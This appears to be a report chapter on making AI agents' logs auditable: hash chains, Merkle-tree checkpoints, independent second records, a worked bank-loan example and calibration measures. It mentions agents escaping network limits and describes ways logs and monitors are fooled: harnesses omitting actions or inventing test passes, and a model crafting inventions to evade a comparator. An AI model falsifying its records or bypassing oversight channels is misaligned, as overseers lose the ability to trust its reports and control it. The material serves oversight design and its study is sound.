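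In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) treat the computer that keeps the log as completely untrusted and hold that it "can and must prove it is operating correctly". Commercial products of the time stored logs on hardware that could add entries but not change them. Crosby and Wallach objected that such a product is secure only if it works correctly, which the customer has to take on trust.

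Somebody would still have to read a tamper-evident log and stop the system. The log could therefore serve a board, an auditor or a public authority equally well, and some supporters see it as a complement to the other three proposals.

### Fingerprints, chains and signatures

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any piece of data, from one word to a year of logs, into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 hash to unknown data, or to find two pieces of data with the same hash. Anyone who saved the hash of a loan file last month can therefore hash the file again today and see whether even one character has changed.

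If the bank stored a hash beside each log entry, a manager could delete an entry and its hash together. A hash chain prevents this by putting the hash of each entry into the next one. Suppose entry 3 records that the agent computed an applicant's income as zero. Entry 4 contains the hash of entry 3, and entry 5 contains the hash of entry 4. If a manager changes the income in entry 3, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 4. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 4, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 5, so the manager has to correct every later entry as well.

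A computer can recompute all the hashes after an altered entry in seconds, so the chain protects the log only if the log's manager cannot replace the latest hash. Because that hash depends on every entry before it, an outsider who holds a copy, called a checkpoint, can detect any change to the log up to that point.

A digital signature shows who issued the checkpoint. The bank signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The bank could still rewrite its log and sign a new checkpoint, but it could not plausibly deny having signed the old one, and the contradiction between the two would be evidence against it.

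### Keys that change after every entry

Intruders who break into a computer often try to erase their traces from its log. In the 1980s the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who was tracking a hacker through a Berkeley laboratory's network, attached a printer to it, because the hacker could not erase paper. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap cryptographic method that protects everything written before the break-in. An earlier version of their work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps:

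1. The computer starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a tag over the hash chain. Only somebody with that key can produce a valid tag.
3. It then hashes the key to get the next one and permanently erases the old one.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or write convincing replacements for the earlier entries. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can compute all the others and check every tag. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property "forward integrity" in 1997.

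Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that the method does not protect entries written after the break-in, when the intruder controls what the computer writes. It also cannot stop an intruder from deleting old entries. The trusted machine will detect the deletion, but only when the two machines next communicate. The owner can shorten that delay by having them communicate more often. With a fast, permanent and secure connection, the computer could simply send every entry away as it wrote it.

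The trusted machine is also a problem because anyone who holds the first key can compute valid tags. An auditor who could check the bank's log could also forge it, which would make the auditor a poor witness in a dispute. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public-key cryptography to let outsiders verify a log without being able to forge one.

All these designs assume that the log's keeper is honest until the break-in and erases the old keys. They suit a bank that fears hackers, but they would not stop the bank itself from keeping a copy of every key and rewriting its own log. Crosby and Wallach drop this assumption and rely instead on outsiders who hold checkpoints and repeatedly demand proofs.

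### A tree with eight entries

A simple chain makes those proofs very long. To show that an old entry belongs to the chain, the bank must supply data for every entry between that one and the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach calculated that in a log of 80 million entries, the proof for a randomly chosen entry would take about 800 megabytes. They arranged the hashes in a tree instead, building on a structure called a Merkle tree. The computer hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. That hash, called the root, serves as the checkpoint.

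Real hashes are too long to work with by hand, so suppose that every fingerprint is a number from 0 to 99. To combine two of them, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. A log with eight entries might look like this:

| Level of the tree | Original log | After somebody edits entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 12, 45, **31**, 8, 77, 20, 59, 65 | 12, 45, **90**, 8, 77, 20, 59, 65 |
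| Pairs | 51, **49**, 71, 32 | 51, **26**, 71, 32 |
| Groups of four | **96**, 37 | **35**, 37 |
| Root | **47** | **64** |

Suppose an auditor holds the checkpoint 47 and wants to know whether entry 3 was in the log. The bank supplies the text of entry 3 and three fingerprints: 8 for entry 4, 51 for entries 1 and 2 together, and 37 for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor first computes the fingerprint of entry 3 from its text and gets 31. The remaining steps are:

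- 3 × 31 + 7 × 8 = 149, which gives 49 for entries 3 and 4;
- 3 × 51 + 7 × 49 = 496, which gives 96 for entries 1 to 4;
- 3 × 96 + 7 × 37 = 547, which gives 47 for the whole log.

The result matches the checkpoint, so entry 3 was in the log with exactly this text. The auditor did not need to see any other entry.

Suppose the lending unit now changes the income in entry 3, and the entry's fingerprint becomes 90. Using the same three supporting fingerprints, the auditor computes 26, then 35, then 64. The checkpoint is still 47, so the proof fails. The edit changes only the four numbers on the path from entry 3 to the root.

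With this toy rule, the lending unit could still cheat. If it claimed that the fingerprint of entry 4 was 97 instead of 8, the edited entry would lead to 3 × 90 + 7 × 97 = 949, which gives 49 and then leads to 47 as before. The unit could find the 97 with simple arithmetic. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a number with SHA-256, and the security of the tree depends on that.

A similar calculation shows that the bank has only added to its log since the last checkpoint. When the log reaches sixteen entries, the old tree becomes the left half of a larger one. If the fingerprint of entries 9 to 16 is 22, the new root is 95, the last two digits of 3 × 47 + 7 × 22 = 295. An auditor who holds both 47 and 95 needs only the 22 to verify that the first eight entries have not changed.

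Each time a log doubles in size, a proof that it contains a particular entry needs only one more fingerprint. In a log of 2²⁰ entries, about a million, a proof needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. If the bank's harness writes 20 entries for each of its 300 weekly applications, the log will take more than three years to reach that size. In Crosby and Wallach's log of 80 million entries, a proof took about 3 kilobytes, which is more than the minimum partly because it included a second path, to the newest entry. Their prototype could add 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core.

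They also found a way to prove that a search result is complete. If the harness flags every refusal, the computer passes the flag up to each fingerprint above that entry. When an auditor asks for all refusals, the bank can prove that the branches it left out contain no flagged entries. The same method lets a company delete old entries on an agreed schedule and prove that it deleted nothing else. The method works only if the harness flags entries correctly when it writes them.

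### Who should hold the checkpoint

If the bank held the only copy of the checkpoint, it could edit entry 3, recompute the tree and replace the original checkpoint, 47, with 64. The altered log would pass every test. Someone whom the people under review don't control therefore has to keep a copy of the original checkpoint.

Who should hold the checkpoints depends on whom the readers distrust. The secretary to the bank's board could file one every evening, which would protect the directors against tampering by the lending unit at almost no cost. A supervisor investigating the whole bank would be less reassured, because the secretary works for the bank. An outside auditor is a better choice, and Crosby and Wallach imagined accounting firms running systems that regularly check their clients' logs. The supervisor could also hold the checkpoints itself. A year of daily checkpoints takes up less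 than 12 kilobytes and contains no readable information about any applicant.

The bank could also publish its checkpoints where nobody can quietly withdraw them. Crosby and Wallach suggest a newspaper, and a company called Surety began printing such fingerprints in *The New York Times* in 1995. A blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers, would also work. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares the options by what a reader has to trust. With a public log or a timestamping service, the reader must trust whoever runs it, and the parties must agree on one in advance. With a public blockchain, the reader only has to trust that the chain keeps running. The paper recommends a blockchain for organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, and considers simpler methods sufficient for internal audits. The bank already has a supervisor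 that both it and its applicants must accept, so a blockchain would add little.

The holder also has to receive checkpoints often and request proofs against them. If the bank delivers a checkpoint every evening, the lending unit can alter the day's entries until then. The bank might also start delivering checkpoints late, so somebody should watch for delays. If the bank knows that nobody will ask for a proof against a particular checkpoint, it can safely tamper with the entries that only that checkpoint covers. Crosby and Wallach conclude that a log nobody audits is not tamper-evident, however good the mathematics. An auditor need not check everything, because random checks would soon expose a company that tampered regularly.

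The bank could also cheat by keeping two logs. It could show its board a log with root 47 and its supervisor another with root 64, each with a matching checkpoint. Both logs would be consistent, so neither reader could find anything wrong alone. If the two readers compare checkpoints for the same number of entries, they will see that the roots differ. If one log is longer, they can demand a proof that it extends the shorter one, which the bank will be unable to provide. The signatures on the two checkpoints would then show that both came from the bank. The readers can make this comparison only if they talk to each other or look in the same public place, so a supervisor would do well to ask the board's secretary for the secretary's copy of the checkpoint.

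A mismatch proves that the log changed, but it cannot restore the original. The supervisor would know that entry 3 was different last month, but not what it said, unless somebody had kept a copy. The law would therefore have to set the consequences of a mismatch. Treating it as a serious breach in itself would give the bank a reason to protect its log. Without such a rule, a bank with something to hide might prefer an unexplained mismatch to a damaging entry.

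### The public logs behind web certificates

The largest public use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system for recording the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browsers used to accept them without any public record. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, obtained a false certificate for Google's websites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google responded by designing public logs of certificates. Nordberg notes in *Auditable logs?* (2014) that these logs use the kind of tree that Crosby and Wallach described.

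In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for its own domain that it had never requested. Thawte, a company owned by Symantec, had issued it during a test. Google did not need access to Symantec's records or help from a regulator to discover it.

This is strong evidence that tree-structured logs can work on a very large scale and expose misconduct by powerful companies. But certificates are public, so Google could search the logs for its own name, whereas a self-employed applicant could not search the bank's. Browsers also enforce the system. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without signed evidence of submission to such logs, so a certificate authority gains little by leaving one out, but a bank's refusal letter takes effect whether or not its harness has logged it.

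### Recorders for AI agents

Agent Flight Recorder applies these methods to AI agents. For each action, it records what the agent proposed, which rules the harness checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records the information and code the agent used, and which other agent, if any, delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because the reasoning varies between versions and developers may forbid customers to log it. The recorder links the events in a hash chain, builds a hash tree from every hundred events and sends the resulting 32-byte checkpoint to a public blockchain. The operator keeps the content. If the operator loses every copy, the checkpoint shows only that a log once existed.

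The costs are low. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the median time to record an event was 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare a checkpoint. Most of the events were artificial, but a replay of 38 real actions by a coding agent showed a similar pattern. The price of publishing checkpoints depends on how many events each one covers and on the blockchain:

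| Events per checkpoint | Applications covered, at 20 events each | Cost per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on Ethereum | Cost per 100,000 events on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Half of one | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 5 | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | 50 | $0.23 | $688.50 |

The researchers measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices, which fluctuate. With a checkpoint every hundred events, recording the bank's 312,000 events a year would cost about $7 at those prices, and the lending unit could rewrite at most about the last five applications undetected. Cost is therefore a weak reason for an operator to refuse to keep such records.

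Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tampering by editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because there is no later entry to check it against. Adding the tree revealed all ten. But the test left later entries unchanged, and a company rewriting its own log would change those to match. In a test closer to that situation, the researchers recorded a second, internally consistent history and compared it with the checkpoints of the first. Only the version with outside checkpoints exposed the false history, at all ten positions. If an operator might rewrite its own log, the outside checkpoint matters more than anything inside the log.

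The recorder's fixed fields also made the log easier to search. When the researchers searched a plain log for one relevant rule check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. Searching the structured log by field returned only the correct one. The researchers had planted the failures and chosen the questions themselves, so the comparison probably overstates their design's advantage, but an auditor with three years of loan records to search would still want those fields.

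Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, start from a different problem. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what its instructions were and who had approved them, but that information is scattered across configuration files, software tools and emails. Their design puts human decisions into the same hash-chained log as technical events. It has three types of entry for them:

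- an approval, for example of a new version or a wider release;
- a waiver, which permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose;
- an attestation, in which somebody states, for example, that an evaluation was complete.

Each one names the person responsible, the reason, any conditions, and the model or deployment it applies to. An organisation can also require every deployment in the log to have an earlier approval.

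This could have helped with the software update that dropped the computed income from the loan agent's log. An investigator would see an entry for the update and could check whether an approval came before it. If there was a waiver, the investigator would know whom to ask. The investigator could not tell from the log alone that the update caused the refusals, because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, the log establishes the order of events and not their causes. They also suggest logging each export of records for review, so that the company can later see who inspected what.

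The free software from Ojewale and colleagues protects less than their full design because it keeps the hash chain in an ordinary file. Anyone who controls the file can change an entry and recompute the rest of the chain. The design allows for outside timestamps or a ledger run by a neutral party, and a bank using the software would need to add one of these. The researchers expect the extra work to be modest but report no measurements of speed or storage.

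### What hardware can attest

None of this shows which program wrote the log. Some processors can provide evidence of that through remote attestation. The processor hashes a program while loading it into a protected area, then signs the hash with a key that depends on a secret built into the chip. An outsider can compare the signed hash with the hash of a published version of the program. If they match and the hardware is sound, that exact program was running.

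Bindschaedler and colleagues propose using this for the gateway through which an agent calls its tools, but have not built it. A supervisor could then verify that the bank was running a gateway that logs every call, instead of relying on the bank's assurance that nobody had switched the logging off. The supervisor would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whoever checked the published program for faults, and whoever made sure the agent had no other route to its tools.

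Physical access is a further weakness, because the organisation under review may own the computer. Crosby and Wallach preferred cryptographic proofs to trusted hardware partly for this reason. In 2025, researchers used an attack called WireTap to extract an attestation key from an Intel server processor, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign false attestations. Attestation makes cheating harder and more deliberate, but it is weakest against an operator that keeps the machine in its own building.

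Hashes, signatures and hash trees can prove that a log entry hasn't changed since it was written. If the operator might rewrite its own log, the proof only covers the period after the first outside checkpoint that includes the entry. These methods cannot show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or reveal events the harness never recorded.

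## Do the records show everything that happened?

Harnesses, the programs that run AI agents, leave things out of their logs even when nobody is trying to hide anything. SWE-agent, a harness widely used in research on coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model asks for three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls never run, so the log correctly shows what the agent did but omits what it tried to do. An auditor would see no gap. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found missing tool calls in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model, and noticed them only because they had kept a separate record.

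One study provides the most direct evidence on whether an oversight body can rely on a log written by the party it is checking. It examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. None kept such a record. Thirteen had nothing similar, and the other three had a log that the harness, the software that runs the agent, only adds to. One of those three logs also had a checksum, but the harness computes it itself.

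An AI model did the reading and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company reached the same overall result. People rechecked 33 of the first model's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26. They did not check its verdicts on this property, so the result would be firmer if somebody repeated the work by hand.

Any of these frameworks could easily add a hash chain. To test what that would achieve, the researchers added one to the log of one harness, aider, and made aider falsify that log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a statement, which the model never wrote, that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them.

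### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could still spot the falsehood. They ran five harnesses on fourteen small programming tasks, twice each, with a seven-minute limit. Eight tasks re-created failures from real production systems, and six came from a standard benchmark. Three AI models and a panel of volunteers then read the logs.

With the log, the models identified the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent or less when they had only the finished code. They were much worse at assessing their own evidence. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and mark whether each one was supported by anything besides the agent's own words. The three models overstated the share with such support by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points.

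The researchers then copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, rewrote one, or added one for something that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could do little better than guess which was altered, so the results apply to careful forgeries.

| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Unaltered logs it called altered |
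|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most forgeries, but it also flagged 42 per cent of the genuine logs as altered. A supervisor who used it to screen a thousand genuine logs could expect about 420 false alarms. The share of forged logs it flagged was 43 points higher than the share of genuine ones, about the same as Sonnet's gap of 44. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and professional auditors might do better.

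Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked whether a log was faithful, Sonnet flagged as doubtful 7 of the 14 logs from which aider had dropped a reply and 5 of 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful logs, so neither model could tell the two kinds apart. Sonnet flagged the invented test report in all 14 logs when asked the same question. But when the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invention every time as the agent's own report. An auditor who starts by asking an AI to summarise a log could also take an invented report as real.

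### A second record of the same run

A harness has to send requests to the model and act on the computer where it runs, whatever it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues recorded both from outside the harness, in a ledger of every request and reply, every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's log. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the ledger, and had invented or rewritten anything that appeared only in the log.

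This comparison caught all 28 of aider's falsified logs. In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules before the runs, switched to a model from a third company, and had the software check one log at a time. It found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It reported omissions in 15 of those 84, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls.

On an earlier set of 115 altered logs in five formats, the software found 109. False alarms are harder to judge on this set. Some entries, such as the output of the last command in a run, never pass through the model, so the software needs a list of exemptions. With the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. After they read the records and added more exemptions, it flagged one. A company that sets up such a comparison should expect many false alarms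 at first, and somebody will have to decide which entries to exempt.

The researchers also tested their method by giving a model the rules and the ledger and asking it to add inventions that the software would miss. The software caught all 65 inventions that the model wrote from scratch. It missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log, because it checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. After a one-line change made each sentence in the ledger count only once, the software caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it raised false alarms on 2 of 21 logs from another harness.

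In a harder case, the harness also gave the model a false result. It changed a failed test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the ledger's copy of the conversation contained the same false result. The ledger's record of programs still showed that the test had failed, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A bank that relied only on a copy of the conversation would have missed it.

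These experiments covered short programming tasks under a single operator. The method depends on that operator being honest, because whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. The researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the strictest test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. However, the ledger omits the text of a run's last command output, and the comparison excludes the prompts that the harness writes.

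Newer models may read logs better than these three did, but even a perfect reader couldn't tell from the log that the harness had failed to write an entry if nothing else in the log depends on that entry.

### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao and colleagues turn that observation into a proof. They start with the kind of claim that companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this as it stands, because it does not say what counts as approval, which emails it covers or where the evidence is. A checkable claim specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

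- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

An auditor can reach three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is "contradicted" if the records establish at least one violation. It is "supported" if the records establish that they include every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor must name the missing record.

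Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log and wants to know whether every email in March had permission. The proof runs as follows:

1. In one possible March, the agent sent emails A and B, both with permission. The log contains A and B, and the claim is true.
2. In another possible March, the agent also sent email C without permission, and the harness did not log it. The log still contains only A and B, but the claim is false.
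3. The auditor sees the same log in both cases, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second March and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Only "undecidable" is safe.

The argument applies to a log of any length, because there could always be one more violation that the harness did not record. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints make no difference, because they protect only recorded entries and email C was never recorded.

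The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Aider's invented test report shows that a harness can do both. Dropping this assumption would still leave both versions of March possible, so the log still could not show which one happened. The proof also assumes that other writers accurately record whatever passes through them and that the audited party cannot alter their records.

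An oversight body can use a company's own log to show that a violation occurred, but not to show that there were no others. For that, it needs a record from someone else in which any violation would have appeared.

### Five findings from one month of email

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to their invented firm, whose agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a permission, called a grant, before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A person can approve several documents for the same recipient in one grant.

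The claim is that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of this policy. Three different teams supply the evidence, which consists of the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

| Evidence | What it shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings alone | The agent can email any address, and somebody has configured an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
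| First email | The server logged an approval for this recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to that recipient four seconds later | This email complied |
| Email to a press address | Somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's interface, but the server's complete log holds no grant for the email | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| An email with no grant in the agent's log | The server's log for that hour disappeared when the firm moved its storage | Undecidable for this email |
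| An extra email | The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows three | Undecidable for this email, because a person may have used the same account |

The email to the press is enough to settle the March claim. Without it, someone would have to match every delivery in March to a grant before the claim had support.

Cases like the extra email would be easier to resolve if the gateway recorded which program sent each email, as well as which account.

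Zhao and colleagues would report the lost server log as a failure of record-keeping, not a breach of the email policy, because the grant may have existed. That is fair to the firm, but a dishonest firm could benefit from losing the records that would show a breach. A regulator could remove that benefit by penalising the loss itself. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing.

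### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office from 1999, calculated how much money each branch should have. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch. The Post Office prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024). English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. This left the accused to produce that evidence, most of which was held by the Post Office and Fujitsu.

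In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), 42 appellants argued before the Court of Appeal that their convictions had rested on the reliability of Horizon, the Post Office's computerised accounting system. The judges quashed the convictions of 39. In those cases, Horizon's data had been essential to the prosecution, and no independent evidence showed that money was missing.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that subpostmasters began to complain of false data almost as soon as Horizon was in use. The Post Office hired forensic accountants to look into the complaints in 2012, ended their work in 2015, and kept defending the system. The inquiry found that Post Office leaders should have known Horizon was faulty (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Compensation had passed £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026 (Lloyd, *Post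 Office scandal*).

Horizon was an accounting program, not an AI agent, but the judges and directors, like someone reading an agent's log, could not test the record using the record alone. To check what managers told them, directors could have asked for comparisons with outside records, such as those of the banks whose customers used the branches.

### Where a second writer can sit

Zhao and colleagues recommend that every deployment name a second person or system to record each type of consequential action, and routinely compare that record with the agent's. Official and expert guidance often recommends less than this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, assigns logging to agent developers, deployers and whoever coordinates a group of agents, any of whom could be the party under examination.

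In the loan example, several candidates already exist:

| Second writer | What it sees | What it misses | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Prompts and replies | Letters and clicks that never enter a prompt; everything, if it keeps no data | The developer, unless the audit concerns the developer |
| A gateway for tools or mail | Each call or letter that passes through it | Anything that takes another route | A department outside the lending unit, or an outside firm if the audit covers the whole bank |
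| The authorisation server | Who approved which action, and when | Whether the action happened; what the approver understood | The team that manages staff accounts, or an outside firm |
| The credit bureau or the applicant | The request or letter that arrived | Anything that never reached them; the reasons for a refusal | Themselves, with the oversight body obtaining their records directly |

Which records to check depends on the claim. The mail gateway's records can reveal a refusal that was logged as a withdrawn application, and the authorisation server's records can show whether an officer approved the refusal. Neither would show an application that the agent lost before deciding it. To check that every application led to a decision, the bank also needs the records of the website where people apply.

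These writers can show that the log has an entry for each refusal, but not that a blank payslip caused a refusal. Staff can then test the agent on the files concerned.

### What a board can ask for

The bank's risk committee could start with a claim in the form Zhao and colleagues describe: "In March, a loan officer approved every refusal before the agent sent the letter, as version 4 of the lending policy requires." The mail gateway's log would show the letters, the authorisation server's log would show the approvals, and the harness's log would show what the lending unit recorded. Each department should send its log straight to the committee's secretary or the internal auditors, so that the lending unit cannot change the other logs to match its own.

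Somebody then has to match each letter to a logged refusal, because totals can hide errors. Suppose the gateway logged 400 refusal letters in March and the harness logged 400 refusals. The totals agree, but only 397 letters match a refusal in the harness's log. Three applicants received refusals that the harness didn't log, and three refusals in its log never led to a letter.

The committee's monthly report could fit on one page. It would give the numbers of matches, entries that appear in only one record, and cases nobody could resolve. It would also list every exemption from the comparison and who approved it, because otherwise staff tired of false alarms could exempt the entries that matter.

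Nian and colleagues propose two useful measures for such a report. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity is whether the entries contain enough detail to reconstruct those actions. In March, the harness logged 397 of 400 letters, a coverage rate of 99.25 per cent. The lending unit could not have calculated that rate from its own log, because the other three letters do not appear in it.

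The second record can be incomplete as well. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because it might have captured only part of the page. In 74 cases the copy stopped exactly at the software's size limit. The fingerprints of these copies were correct, but they might cover only the beginning of a page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a coverage statement, which would show whether the observation finished, what it left out, and why. If a gateway log was offline for two hours in March, the gap should be noted on its first page.

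The committee can test the arrangement by having internal auditors submit a few invented applications and delete the resulting entries from the copy of the harness's log used in the comparison. If the next report does not mention the letters those applications produced, the comparison is not working.

### Objections to a second writer

Operators may object to the cost. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the ledger needed to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. The software took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The bank already has a mail gateway, so its main expense would be staff to investigate mismatches. Nobody has measured that expense in a working company.

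A second record also gives private information another place to leak from. A second full copy of every prompt would include every applicant's income. Zhao and colleagues would keep only the fields that the verdict requires, and limit who can read them and for how long. To match letters, the bank needs an application number, a time and the type of letter. This smaller record would reveal a missing refusal but not an altered income, so the board has to decide which kinds of error justify keeping more.

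Collusion is harder to prevent. The proof by Zhao and colleagues depends on an accurate independent writer, and Ghanem and Al-Bander assume in their grading scheme that the parties do not secretly cooperate. If the lending unit and the IT department answer to the same executive, their records could match and both be false. A third department under that executive would not help much. A record from another employer, such as the credit bureau, would help more, because people in two organisations would have to agree to falsify their records and then keep quiet. Even then, an applicant who kept the refusal letter could use it to show that the records were false.

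The last objection is that an agent may act without passing through any gateway. In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by running each agent on a closed network whose only exit was the program that recorded its traffic. No other outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. But those agents were fixing small programs and had little reason to look for a way out. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found a route to the internet even though they, too, were supposed to have no access.

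Zhao and colleagues accept that no set of records can prove that nothing bypassed all of them. The bank can make a bypass less likely by giving the mail password only to the gateway, so the agent cannot send a letter by itself. It can also ask a random sample of applicants each month what they received and compare their answers with the gateway's log.

### A test in a working organisation

The proof shows that an auditor cannot rule out unrecorded violations from a log alone. It is still unclear how often real logs omit something important, and whether auditors with a second record would find the omissions at a reasonable cost. When Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with their ledger, they found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all came from SWE-agent, so the rate for another harness could be much higher or lower.

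Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method, but they describe a way to test it. Researchers would plant known violations and keep a complete reference record. They would then delete fields, whole entries or the independent record, and re-sign the shortened log so that it still verified. They would count false accusations and correct verdicts, including correct findings of "undecidable", and measure how long each check took.

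The most informative test would run in several working organisations for a few months, using planted violations on a list hidden from both the operator and the auditors. One group of auditors would receive only the agent's log, and another would also receive the second writer's record. If the second group found many more of the planted violations without accusing many honest staff, regulators would have good grounds to require a second writer. If it did about as well as the first, or spent most of its time on harmless mismatches, the extra record would be hard to justify outside the riskiest uses.

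## What calibration records show and how a board can check them

Many agents can attach a confidence level to each answer, and a board can compare those levels with the results to see how often the agent was wrong and whether staff could have known which cases to check. Even a complete log doesn't show this on its own. An agent is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence turn out right, and likewise at other levels. The bank could then accept the most confident answers without review and have loan officers check the rest. If only 60 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence turn out right, the same arrangement lets many errors through.

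The bank can check whether the agent worked out a refused applicant's income correctly, even though it never finds out whether that applicant would have repaid. If the agent states its confidence in every income figure, the internal auditors can later work out the same incomes from the original documents, without seeing the agent's figures. Each line of the calibration record then contains the agent's stated confidence and whether its figure matched the auditors' figure.

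### Two measures

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, summarises such a record in one number:

Brier score = Σ(*p* − *y*)² / *n*

For each of the *n* cases, *p* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average squared difference between *p* and *y*, so lower is better. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily: a wrong answer adds 0.81 to the sum if the agent stated 90 per cent confidence, and 0.25 if it stated 50. In the long run, an agent gets its best score by stating the true probability that it is right.

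Expected calibration error sorts the cases into groups by stated confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent and 90 to 100:

Expected calibration error = Σ(*m* / *n*) × |*c* − *a*|

For each group of cases, the measure takes the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of right answers. It then averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Because this treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts overall accuracy from average confidence and keeps the sign, which is positive when the model is overconfident overall.

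A board needs both the signed gap and the expected calibration error. Suppose an agent states 90 per cent confidence in each of a hundred cases and gets 80 right, then states 60 per cent in each of another hundred and gets 70 right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75 per cent, so the signed gap is zero, but the expected calibration error is 10 points.

### Two hundred income figures

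Suppose the auditors check 200 income figures that the agent stated with 90 per cent confidence, and 160 are right.

- The accuracy is 160 / 200, or 80 per cent, so the gap is 10 points.
- Each right figure adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum, which makes 1.6 for all 160.
- Each wrong figure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which makes 32.4 for all 40.
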